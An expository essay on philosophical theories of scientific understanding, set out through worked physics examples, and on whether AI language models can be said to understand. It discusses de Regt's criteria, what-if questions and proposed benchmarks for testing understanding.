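# Judging Scientific Understanding by Abilities, in Humans and in AI Systems

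## What it is to understand, and what a language model does

Scientific understanding is understanding why a phenomenon occurs, usually through an explanation based on a theory. Scientists in most fields aim for it, but philosophers disagree about what it consists of. On the ability view, understanding consists of what an agent can do, or at least people should judge it that way. The relevant abilities include explaining the phenomenon and working out how it would change under other conditions. On the internal-model view, understanding requires particular representations or mechanisms inside the agent. The dispute began with humans and now includes language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. "There's definitely no consensus," the researcher Keyon Vafa said of the field's attempts to define understanding, in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025).

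### Two students and a falling body

Suppose two students, Ruth and Omar, have both learned the law of falling bodies. A body that starts from rest falls a distance d = ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. Ruth can recite the law and put numbers into it, so she can work out that a body falls 19.6 metres in two seconds, but she can't say what would change on the Moon. Omar can explain that the Moon's gravity is about a sixth as strong as the Earth's, so g drops to about 1.6 and the body falls only a little more than three metres in the same time. He can add that the distance still grows with the square of the time, and that a feather would fall as fast as a hammer because there is no air to slow it.

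Both students know the law. Knowing a fact can be easy, and a person can know it while knowing little about anything related to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining just by opening their eyes, but has no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and it concerns connections. Even a person who understands something as trivial as why a coffee cup spilled links the spill to the knee that jostled the table. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm asks what people gain when they go from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why. One answer, with roots in Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause.

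Whether that is enough depends on what counts as having an explanation. If a reliable source tells you that the Moon's gravity causes the tides, you know why there are tides. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard holds that you would still keep asking questions until you had some idea of how the cause produces the effect. Ruth could likewise get an explanation second-hand, by memorising the sentence "bodies fall because gravity pulls on them", and be no better able to answer the question about the Moon.

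*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory of understanding to nine fields, from mathematics to psychology. According to this theory, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists when its qualities let them use it, given their skills and background knowledge. One sign of this is that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Omar does this when he sees, before computing anything, that the body will fall more slowly on the Moon.

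Feeling that you understand something is different from understanding it. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that a poor explanation can remove someone's puzzlement just as well as a good one can. Conspiracy theories often do this. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has documented how often people have the feeling without the understanding. Many think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be badly wrong. So Ruth may be quite sure that she understands falling bodies, and Omar may feel nothing in particular, but this doesn't settle whether either of them understands.

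### Representations, abilities and dispositions

One can describe the difference between the students by what is in their heads. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a mental representation as a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. When you see a cab coming and step out of its way, the usual explanation is that some inner state stands for the cab and guides what you do. Such a state can be wrong, as when a person mistakes a white wall for a red one. In these terms, Omar has an inner model of falling bodies in which the strength of gravity can vary, and Ruth has only a stored formula.

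We can also describe the difference by what the students can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Under this definition, speaking French is an ability but, oddly, understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not normally an action. An account of understanding based on such abilities therefore has to name the actions involved, such as explaining, predicting, or answering the question about the Moon.

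Abilities belong to agents. Things that are not agents have dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass would break if something struck it. Abilities and dispositions exist even when they are not being exercised or triggered. A glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf, and a trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when miles from the nearest court.

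This makes them easy to misjudge from a single occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. In a companion case, a styrofoam dish is not fragile but would end up in pieces if struck, because someone nearby who hates the sound of styrofoam would hear it and tear the dish apart.

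Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky made famous in linguistics. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* defines competence as roughly what one can do under amenable conditions, and performance as what one actually does once extraneous factors come in. A person whose view of the page is blocked can't read it, but still has the capacity to read. Omar might fail the question about the Moon because he has a fever or misreads it, and Ruth might pass it because she has seen last year's exam. Comparisons between people and machines face the same problem. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up a warning from the psychologist Chaz Firestone that people and machines often get a task under different conditions, so a gap in their scores need not reflect a gap in competence.

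### Does system S understand target T?

The question of whether AI systems understand is too vague to answer as it stands. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose asking "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target of understanding, and specifying S, T and the relation between them. The target matters because a system might understand English syntax but not the meanings of words, and because understanding a programming language may differ in kind from understanding a person. For the system, Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, which apply to people as well as machines.

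| Level | What S includes | A question about machines | A question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or design, before anyone trains a particular instance | Do language models in general understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
| Trained system | One or more base systems after training, with their settings frozen | Does GPT-4 understand English? | Do the graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
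| Embedded system | A trained system with access to outside resources while it works | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
| Distributed system | A trained system together with its resources, or several systems, as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

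Many products that look like one trained system pass each query to one of several models, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

An older survey shows the problem with leaving the terms unspecified. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report that 480 natural-language processing researchers responded to a question about whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. Here S is a base system and T is all of natural language, but the phrase "non-trivial sense" left each respondent to decide what relation between S and T counts as understanding. Two respondents could have agreed on every fact about language models and still given opposite answers.

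Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of the relation itself. Their "model-based" account is the internal-model view, on which understanding depends on a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Their "ability-based" account is the stronger form of the ability view, on which a system's performance constitutes its understanding, whatever internal features produce it. Philosophers who focus on abilities choose different ones, including making predictions, solving problems, recognising instances of the target and weighing rival explanations. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) choose retrieving relevant information, explaining, and saying how things would differ under changed conditions. Hybrid accounts require both the right internal properties and the right abilities.

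Either core account can add further requirements. One is that the model or ability must have arisen through a suitable causal connection with the target. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". Someone looking for an internal model would ask which image features the system associates with that class, and someone interested in abilities would check which pictures get the label. Someone interested in causal history would ask what the training pictures for that class showed. They showed strawberries, and under the causal requirement that fact helps to settle what the system understands, if it understands anything.

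Understanding may also require subjective experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet had the experiences that go with the word, not that she is misusing it. Some philosophers think such experience matters mainly for understanding other people, such as someone in grief, while others would require it more widely.

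Understanding also comes in degrees, and accounts differ on what makes it deeper. On the internal-model view, a model that contains Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of the planets, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On the ability view, depth depends on how well and how widely the system performs. If causal history counts, a system trained on pictures and descriptions of strawberries has an advantage over one trained on descriptions alone. A person who has tasted a strawberry also has an advantage if experience counts.

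### Performance as understanding, or as evidence of it

Suppose Omar answers the question about the Moon and twenty more like it. His success can be interpreted in two ways. On the constitutive claim, understanding falling bodies consists in performing well across the relevant range of questions, and there is no further fact about Omar to find out. On the evidential claim, his performance is only a sign of his understanding, which is something else, such as an accurate inner model. Fragility fits the constitutive pattern, because being fragile just is tending to break when struck. Fever fits the evidential pattern, because it is good evidence of an infection, but either can occur without the other.

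Even someone who accepts the constitutive claim, that understanding is an ability, has to infer Omar's ability from his exam score, because twenty-one answers are a small sample of what he could do. Chen and colleagues find the same kind of inference in how AI researchers use benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI systems. Researchers who report a good score on a set of reasoning problems usually want to credit the system with reasoning in general, so they design tests with cases unlike those in the training data. Everyone in the dispute therefore treats a score as evidence, but they disagree about what it is evidence of and whether understanding involves anything beyond the ability.

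Once observers have established that a system has the relevant abilities, a discovery about its internal workings could still show that it fails to understand if the evidential claim is right, but not if the constitutive claim is right. Chen and colleagues illustrate this difference with two programs that predict how far a body falls, one from stored observations and the other from a formula. Two scientists can agree on every score the programs receive and still disagree about which program understands more.

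Evidence of understanding also depends on background assumptions. A high mark on a bar exam is fair evidence that a law graduate understands the law, partly because people with such marks tend to have relevant knowledge and experience. The same mark from an AI system supports the same conclusion only if similar assumptions hold for it. Writers do not always make clear whether they intend the evidential claim or the constitutive one. Barman and colleagues argue that understanding "can and should be assessed" by what an agent can do, which is compatible with the evidential claim, but a little later they describe a conception that "defines understanding in terms of abilities", which is the constitutive claim.

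### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly units affect one another. Large models have billions or trillions of them. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "on the Moon a hammer falls more", a good model puts most of the probability on "slowly". To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

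The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network over enormous collections of web pages, books and other text. At each position, they compare its prediction with the token that follows. If the network gave that token the probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average penalty. This is called next-token prediction. After pre-training, the network can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

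In post-training, developers train the network further to answer questions, using examples of good answers and people's judgements of which of two answers is better. For problems in mathematics or programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. The network still outputs probabilities for the next token, but these now depend on which answers were rewarded as well as on which words tend to follow which in the original training text.

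Many current systems also use tools. The model writes a request for a web search, a calculation or a run of computer code. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then continues. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this makes the trained system an embedded one. If a model answers the question about the Moon by looking up the strength of lunar gravity and running a short program, we can ask whether the model understands falling bodies with the help of its tools, or whether the model and tools understand them as a unit. These questions are about different systems and may have different answers.

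## Understanding as the ability to explain and to answer what-if questions

The ability view has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which imagines a pupil who watches a teacher write down a number series and exclaims that he can go on. The pupil may have thought of a formula or felt relief, but so could someone who then writes the wrong numbers. A correct start does not prove understanding either. Another pupil, told to keep adding 2, does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. We judge whether a pupil understands the rule by how he uses it, and Wittgenstein thought the word "understand" was closely related to "can" and "is able to".

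Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A boy can pick up chess by watching others and play within the rules without being able to state them. Ryle also argued that know-how can't always consist in consulting rules. People can consult a rule well or badly, so doing it well would require consulting a second rule, and so on without end. He held that understanding takes know-how too, and that following someone else's chess game takes some of the same competence as playing one.

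Neither of them offered a theory of scientific understanding, and for decades philosophers of science had little interest in one. De Regt (2019) recounts in *From Explanation to Understanding* that Hempel told philosophers to study the logic of explanation and leave understanding to psychologists, because what is comprehensible varies from person to person. De Regt agrees that it varies and builds this variation into his theory.

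### De Regt's two criteria

De Regt set out the theory in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). Under its first criterion, we understand a phenomenon scientifically if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and respects two basic values, empirical adequacy (fit with what people observe) and internal consistency. De Regt calls these values because scientists may rank and apply them differently from case to case.

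Intelligibility is central to de Regt's account. An intelligible theory is one that scientists can use, which for de Regt mainly means building models that explain phenomena. Simplicity, familiarity or a causal story can help. In the 1920s, Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's quantum theory was unintelligible because it consisted of abstract mathematics and gave no picture of the atom. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt describes such pictures as a tool that many physicists find useful but that not every theory must supply. A physicist who is comfortable with the mathematics may not need one. Whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends on who is using it and can change over time, as de Regt and Dieks already held in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003).

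The second criterion is De Regt's test for intelligibility, CIT₁. Omar passed it when he saw, before computing anything, that a body falls more slowly on the Moon. Passing the test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but failing it does not show that the theory is unintelligible. The subscript in CIT₁ leaves room for other tests, which theories with little mathematics may need.

De Regt and Dieks take their example, the kinetic theory of gases, from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's lectures. According to this theory, a gas is a vast number of freely moving molecules, and its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls of the container. If someone heats a gas in a sealed, rigid box, the molecules move faster on average, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. If someone instead pushes in a piston while keeping the temperature constant, the molecules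 have less far to travel between impacts, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure also rises. A person who can reason like this finds the theory intelligible, even without calculating anything.

The exact result is p = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where p is the pressure, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each, ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds and V the volume. If every molecule moves twice as fast, the pressure goes up fourfold. Someone could get that answer by putting numbers into the formula, but someone who understands the theory can also explain why the speed is squared: each molecule hits the wall twice as often, and each hit delivers twice the push.

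Using a theory also takes judgement about what to leave out of a model. Physicists had found that warming air by one degree takes about 1.4 times as much heat at constant pressure as at constant volume. Kinetic theory gives this ratio as (f + 2)/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can store energy by moving. A rigid molecule that can travel in three directions and spin about three axes has f = 6, which gives a ratio of 1.33, clearly too low. In 1876 Boltzmann proposed treating the molecules as smooth dumbbells. Collisions can't set a smooth dumbbell spinning about its long axis, so f = 5 and the ratio is 1.4.

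Real molecules are not rigid dumbbells, and it took quantum theory to explain why their other motions store so little energy at ordinary temperatures. De Regt thinks false or idealised models like the dumbbell model can still provide understanding. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he argues that the crucial condition is whether scientists can use the theory, not whether it is true.

That leaves the account open to an objection raised in a review of de Regt's book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Just-so stories, which people make up to fit the facts they already have, can be intelligible, consistent and in line with observation. The reviewer also asks what it takes for an explanation to be "based on" a theory, since de Regt says only that it need not be a derivation. A third difficulty is that de Regt accepts that in some contexts the length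 of a flagpole's shadow explains the height of the pole. Given the position of the Sun, you can calculate either from the other, but most people would say that the height explains the shadow and not the other way round.

### What-if questions and Hills's six abilities

The philosopher James Woodward answers the flagpole problem without this concession. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that an explanation shows how the outcome would change if we changed the factors it cites. If you double the height of the pole, the length of the shadow doubles too. If you lengthen the shadow by waiting for the Sun to sink, the pole's height stays the same. So the pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the other way around. Woodward calls the questions that an explanation lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", or w-questions for short.

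In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski apply this idea about explanations to the people who have them. They tie understanding to the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. The wider the range of what-if questions people can answer about a phenomenon, the better they understand it. They also let people use diagrams, models and computers to reach the answers, so the one who understands may be a scientist together with a simulation.

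Alison Hills drew up a longer list of abilities. She first used it to explain what a person lacks who has learned moral truths only from others, and then generalised it in *Understanding Why* (2016). Let p be something that is the case and q the reason why. A person who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
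3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. draw the matching conclusion p′ from a similar but different reason q′;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

In the example of the student Omar, p is the fact that a hammer falls more slowly on the Moon than on Earth, and q is the Moon's weaker gravity. Omar shows the fourth ability when he is told that gravity on Mars is a little over a third as strong as on Earth and concludes that a hammer falls more slowly there than on Earth, but faster than on the Moon. He shows the sixth when he is told that hammers fall faster on some other planet than on Earth and suggests that its gravity is stronger. Ruth could memorise enough sentences to imitate the second and fifth abilities, but this would not help her with new cases unless she happened to have memorised those as well.

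Hills's fourth ability is close to answering a what-if question. The fifth and sixth involve reasoning from an outcome back to its reason, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. A test made only of what-if questions could therefore fail to detect that someone who predicts well is poor at diagnosis.

### Three conditions for an agent

Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, start from his criteria and rewrite them as conditions on an agent. To find out how far an agent A scientifically understands a phenomenon P, they say, we should assess how far A meets three conditions:

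1. A has "a sufficiently complete representation of P". In practice this means access to enough relevant information, whether from memory, a database or the internet.
2. A can generate "internally consistent and empirically adequate explanations of P". The two adjectives are de Regt's basic values.
3. A can establish "a broad range of relevant, correct counterfactual inferences regarding P". A counterfactual inference is a conclusion about how P would be, or would have been, under different circumstances.

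They propose to measure the first condition with what-questions, the second with why-questions and the third with w-questions. De Regt's original criteria did not include what-questions. *Understanding Physics* (2021) had argued that de Regt's theory, like Grimm's, misses a crucial part of scientific understanding by leaving them out.

The new conditions also concern a particular agent, who may be a student, a program or a scientist working with a program, whereas de Regt's criterion describes when a phenomenon is understood without mentioning who understands it. They no longer mention an intelligible theory. Where de Regt required seeing a theory's qualitative consequences, the third condition requires drawing counterfactual inferences. The two overlap a good deal, since "the pressure would rise if you heated the gas" is an example of both. But de Regt's test rules out exact calculation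 and the third condition doesn't, so a program that answered every question about the gas by simulating billions of molecules could meet the third condition without anything like Boltzmann's quick reasoning.

De Regt's first criterion was also all or nothing. Barman and colleagues make understanding a matter of degree because they want to measure it. A yes-or-no criterion could not distinguish a bright schoolchild from a rock if neither met it, or rank two physicists who both did. A graded criterion can show how much an agent understands and compare it with others.

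An anonymous reviewer asked why w-questions would not be enough. Barman and colleagues reply that an agent who can answer w-questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but that someone may be able to explain a phenomenon without being able to say how it would change under different conditions. They want to credit that person with a less sophisticated understanding rather than none. It is doubtful, though, that being able to answer w-questions guarantees being able to answer why-questions, because a formula can sometimes supply the answer to a w-question without any explanation, as one of their own examples shows.

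### Questions about a spring

Barman and colleagues divide why-questions into questions about a single fact, questions about why one thing happened rather than another, and questions about why two things resemble each other. What-if questions (w-questions) can be backward-looking, about what would have happened if the starting conditions had been different, or forward-looking, about what would happen if someone intervened. Some change a quantity already in the model of the system, and others introduce an event from outside it.

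Barman and colleagues illustrate the last distinction with a mass on a spring. A 0.5 kg mass slides without friction on a level table, attached to a spring with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre. If you pull the mass aside and let go, it moves back and forth. Its period, the time it takes to complete one full cycle, is T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k the stiffness. Here the period is 2π√(0.5/20), or about 0.99 seconds.

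| Type | Subtype | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Value | What is the stiffness of the spring? | 20 newtons per metre, so it pulls back with 20 newtons for each metre of stretch |
| Why | Single fact | Why does the mass move back and forth? | The spring pulls it towards its rest position, and it is still moving when it gets there, so it overshoots |
| Why | Contrast | Why does a 10 cm pull give the same period as a 5 cm pull, rather than a longer one? | The mass has twice as far to go, but the spring pulls twice as hard, so it moves twice as fast |
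| Why | Resemblance | Why do the mass and a gently swinging pendulum both keep steady time? | In both, the force towards the rest position grows in proportion to the distance from it |
| W | Changed quantity | What would happen to the period if the spring were four times as stiff? | It would halve, to about 0.50 seconds |
| W | Outside event | What would happen if the spring broke? | The mass would stop oscillating and would have no period |

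Ruth could answer the question about the stiffer spring without understanding springs, by replacing 20 with 80 in the formula and reading off the result. So we can't assume that anyone who can answer w-questions can also answer why-questions. The question about the broken spring is harder for her because the formula no longer applies, and she can't learn that from the formula itself. If the spring breaks as the mass passes its rest position, the mass slides away at the speed it had, about 0.32 metres per second after a 5 cm pull. If the spring breaks at the far end of the swing, where the mass is momentarily still, it stays there. To work this out, she has to know what the spring was doing before it broke. Barman and colleagues say that good answers to w-questions require knowing when an explanation applies, and questions about outside events test this much better than questions about changed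 quantities.

### Scoring, and why the weights matter

Barman and colleagues call on each scientific community to write tests for its own field, because its experts know which questions cover a phenomenon properly. Language models might help to write questions. The experts should vary the format and difficulty of the questions, word them clearly, run each test several times and keep the answers off the internet as far as they can. The tests would go into a shared collection, the Scientific Understanding Benchmark, supervised by an independent group of experts. Some w-questions could be ones that nobody can answer yet. If a machine answered one and later research confirmed the answer, that would be evidence of new scientific understanding.

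An agent's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly and how much each question is weighted. Barman and colleagues do not specify the weights or the score that would count as sufficient understanding. These choices can change the outcome. Suppose a test has ten questions of each type. One agent gets 10 what-questions, 7 why-questions and 2 w-questions right, and a second gets 6 of each. If all questions count equally, the first agent scores higher, 19 to 18. If what-, why- and w-questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first agent scores 10 + 14 + 6 = 30 and the second scores 6 + 12 + 18 = 36.

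A less steep scale would also reverse the order. If what- and why-questions have a weight of 1, the second agent scores higher whenever a w-question is worth more than 1.25 points. More testing will not reveal the correct weights, because choosing them means deciding how much explaining and what-if reasoning matter to understanding compared with knowing the facts. Publishing the three scores separately would be more informative, since readers could see that the first agent knows many facts but can do little with them.

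### From proposal to physics benchmark

The benchmark was still unfinished in late 2025. In January of that year, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Large Physics Models* that no existing benchmark specifically targeted scientific understanding, and described how physicists might evaluate AI models built for their field. Evaluators would keep some test items unpublished, since published ones tend to end up in training data. To tell reasoning from memorisation, they would ask for step-by-step explanations, pose counterfactual questions and use problems unlike those in the training data. They would also compare the models with human experts on research-level problems, check whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, and distinguish several levels of understanding. Evaluators could go beyond questions and answers by removing parts of a model's training data, or probing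 its inner workings, to find out where an ability comes from.

Six months later, the group presented a framework for a benchmark in fundamental physics in *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025). Its three question types, based only "loosely" on the earlier ones, are multiple-choice questions, problems with a single correct mathematical answer, and programming challenges such as picking out rare particle collisions from a mass of data. Physicists with a doctorate or equivalent experience submit questions, and at least three other experts check each one and rate its difficulty from 1 to 5. For the first two types, a correct answer earns points in proportion to the difficulty rating, which stands in for the understanding the question requires. The three types count equally until there is evidence for a better weighting. The preliminary results cover only a handful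 of sample questions.

This design is easier to score than the original proposal, but it measures something else. The score no longer distinguishes explaining a phenomenon from saying how it would change, and an obscure fact rated 5 earns more than a revealing what-if question rated 2. One sample question is why the Higgs boson, an elementary particle, decays mostly into bottom quarks. The correct option is that the top quark is too heavy. A model can pick that option by ruling out the other three, whereas the second of the 2024 conditions requires an agent to be able to generate explanations. Barman and colleagues accept that educated guesses can succeed on multiple-choice questions, and they put more trust in problems that require many steps.

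*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not set out to measure understanding, but it comes closer to what-if questions because it includes 43 problems about what follows when the conditions of a theory are changed.

### Testing understanding by teaching

Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). A teacher, either human or machine, explains a scientific theory and its characteristic qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a variety of contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding. The idea is that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it.

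Barman and colleagues raise three objections to the test. It does not separate understanding from teaching ability, so an excellent physicist with a hopeless student would fail. A teacher who understands nothing can also pass, because the referee cannot tell the teacher from the student if their explanations are equally bad. And the test is vague about which contexts to use and what makes an explanation trivial, so the result may depend on the referee.

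They keep the teacher and the student but drop the comparison by a referee. The student takes a test on the phenomenon, spends time with the teacher, and then takes a second test with different questions on the same material. The rise in the student's score indicates how well the teacher conveyed understanding. A separate test measures the teacher's own understanding. If a student scores 9 out of 30 before the lessons and 21 after, the teacher gets credit for a 12-point gain, regardless of the teacher's own test score.

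Separating the two scores deals with the first two objections. A gain alone would not show that the teacher understands anything, since a good textbook can raise a student's marks too. Students also often do better the second time they sit the same kind of test, even without teaching. Comparing them with students who had no lessons would show how much of the gain is due to the teacher. Barman and colleagues think their version would be most useful if an AI system discovered something that no human yet understood, and people needed to know whether the system had managed to explain the discovery to them.

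### De Regt's hesitation about machines

In the November 2025 interview with Brain Inspired, de Regt was more cautious than in the paper he had co-written. After describing the benchmark and the abilities it would measure, he said of machines that pass such tests, "I'm still hesitant to say that it's real understanding." He was not sure that the behavioural approach fitted his own theory, saying "We give up something that is quite crucial in my own account," by which he meant the requirement that whoever understands a phenomenon has an intelligible theory of it.

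De Regt had developed that account by studying the history of physics, with human scientists rather than AI in mind. If only humans can have theories in the relevant sense, machines can't understand anything scientifically, almost by definition. He did not want to draw that conclusion. He mentioned the philosopher Florian Boge, who asks whether neural networks contain something that functions like concepts without being concepts. Further work of this kind might show that AI systems also have something like theories, in which case the theory requirement could stay. But showing this would require looking inside the machines, which the 2024 test was meant to make unnecessary.

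De Regt and his colleagues had set out to find what machines can understand, but he also wondered whether that was the right question to start with. By the time of the interview, he thought it might matter more how scientists can work with machines and whether people can make sense of what the machines produce.

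## The arguments for judging understanding by performance

De Regt's hesitation raises the question of why anyone should take good test performance as real understanding, in a machine or a person. Barman and colleagues give four main arguments, besides claiming that their view needs fewer entities than its rivals. The four concern how we judge people, what can produce understanding, how understanding differs from knowledge, and how far we can trust the feeling of understanding. An argument may support the constitutive claim, that understanding consists in performing well, or only the evidential claim, that performing well is a sign of understanding.

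### Equal treatment of people and machines

1. We judge how well people understand something by what they do, for example in exams and exercises, and hardly ever by inspecting the mechanisms inside them.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard as people.
3. So we should judge how well machines understand something by what they do.

The first premise describes ordinary practice fairly well. Physics teachers, for example, test understanding by setting problems. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), Ylikoski says people show that they understand something by controlling, predicting or explaining it. A mechanic who can repair more of the faults in an engine understands it better, other things being equal. An astronomer can't control a comet but can predict when it will return. Scientists also have to explain, because science requires them to state the principles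 they rely on. In all these cases, Ylikoski argues, we compare a performance with a standard and don't guess at the person's inner representations.

Examiners do care how a student arrived at an answer, though. They ban phones, and many want to see the working. If Ruth, the student who has memorised the law of falling bodies, passes an exam using a hidden earpiece, her teacher will cancel the mark even though every answer is correct. The ability view can account for this, since the exam was meant to show what Ruth could do alone. But the teacher had to find out how Ruth got her answers, and could not do so from the answers alone.

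Mitchell and Krakauer object to the second premise. They argue that psychological tests may be reliable guides to people's general abilities but not to those of AI systems, because interpreting the results can depend on assumptions that hold only for human minds. This is the difficulty with giving an AI system a bar exam or a physics exam. A student who solves ten unfamiliar problems has probably learned the principle, because few people could memorise enough solved problems to manage without it. A language model trained on hundreds of billions of words may have stored far more patterns than any student could, so ten correct answers are weaker evidence that it will get the eleventh right.

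Mitchell and Krakauer's main example is BERT, an early language model from Google. In one test, BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with a short argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that stealing a car is a felony and that it is not. BERT did almost as well as people on the whole test. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict which statement was correct. When they changed the items so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

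This is a good reason not to give machines human exams unchanged, but it doesn't show that judging understanding by performance is wrong. The researchers exposed BERT's shortcut by changing the questions and checking the score, and they could have caught a student using the same shortcut that way. We can treat people and machines equally by holding both to one standard, success across the relevant range of cases, while giving them different tests because they are likely to fail in different ways. But designing such tests is easier if we know how a system works and what its developers trained it on. Mitchell and Krakauer call for new benchmarks and for methods that reveal the mechanisms behind the answers.

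Even with well-designed tests, the argument supports only the evidential claim, because it concerns how we find out whether someone understands. Astronomers have discovered many planets by the wobble each one causes in its star, but the wobble is only evidence of the planet. Ylikoski draws the stronger conclusion that understanding is a behavioural concept, partly because we judge whether someone's inner model is correct by how they perform, and not the other way round. But astronomers also judge their ideas about an unseen planet by the wobble. To establish the constitutive claim, we would have to show that we should credit people who perform well with understanding no matter what we discovered inside them, which our use of exams does not show.

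### Many possible mechanisms

Some critics deny that language models understand on the grounds that they work differently from brains. Barman and colleagues mention the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose scepticism rests partly on this difference. Their answer can be put as follows:

1. The difference from human brains would rule out understanding in machines only if human mechanisms were the only ones that could produce it.
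2. Nobody has shown that they are.
3. So the difference does not show that machines cannot understand.

A clock can keep time with a pendulum, a quartz crystal or caesium atoms. Philosophers call things that can work in more than one way "multiply realisable", and in the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are multiply realisable too. If Putnam was right, a creature with a nervous system very different from ours could be in pain, and a machine might be able to understand.

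The argument shows that understanding may not require human mechanisms, but not that any mechanism would do. Every working clock has a part that repeats at a steady rate and a part that keeps count. Similarly, understanding might require an inner model of how effects depend on causes, whether brain cells or the parameters of a neural network carry it. Someone who thinks understanding requires such a model can therefore accept the whole argument, unless they also think it requires human biology. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on compact causal models of this kind. They cite the move from Ptolemy's epicycles (circles moving on circles) to Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity as an example of progress towards such models. They leave open whether language models form anything similar.

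Ylikoski thinks an inner model is plausibly among the causes of a person's understanding but shouldn't be equated with it, just as legs make walking possible but walking doesn't consist of legs. On this view, understanding consists of the ability to perform correctly, whatever produces that ability. The existence of many possible mechanisms doesn't establish this constitutive claim, because even if understanding consisted of having an accurate inner model, there could be many ways to build one.

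Human scientists are the only uncontroversial example of beings that understand, so we also can't settle the matter by checking how other such beings work. To decide whether a machine is a second example, we would already need to know whether performance is enough. Mitchell and Krakauer consider whether enormous systems of statistical correlations might give a machine abilities equivalent to human understanding without human-like concepts. They ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations "spurious", and suggest that such a machine might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Anyone who accepts the constitutive claim would agree. The argument from many mechanisms gives no reason to agree or disagree, because it is about what understanding does not require and leaves open what is enough for it. It does remove one reason for ignoring a machine's performance, so it indirectly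 gives the evidential claim some support.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Barman and colleagues trace the internal-model view to an analogy with knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. A belief is a state of mind, so if understanding is a kind of knowledge, it seems to be a state of mind too. De Regt's argument against this runs as follows:

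1. People can know only what is true, but scientists can understand phenomena by means of idealised models and false theories.
2. The criteria for scientific understanding vary between historical periods and between disciplines, which would be hard to explain if understanding were a kind of knowledge.
3. A person can know many facts about a phenomenon without understanding why it occurs.
4. So understanding is not a kind of knowledge.
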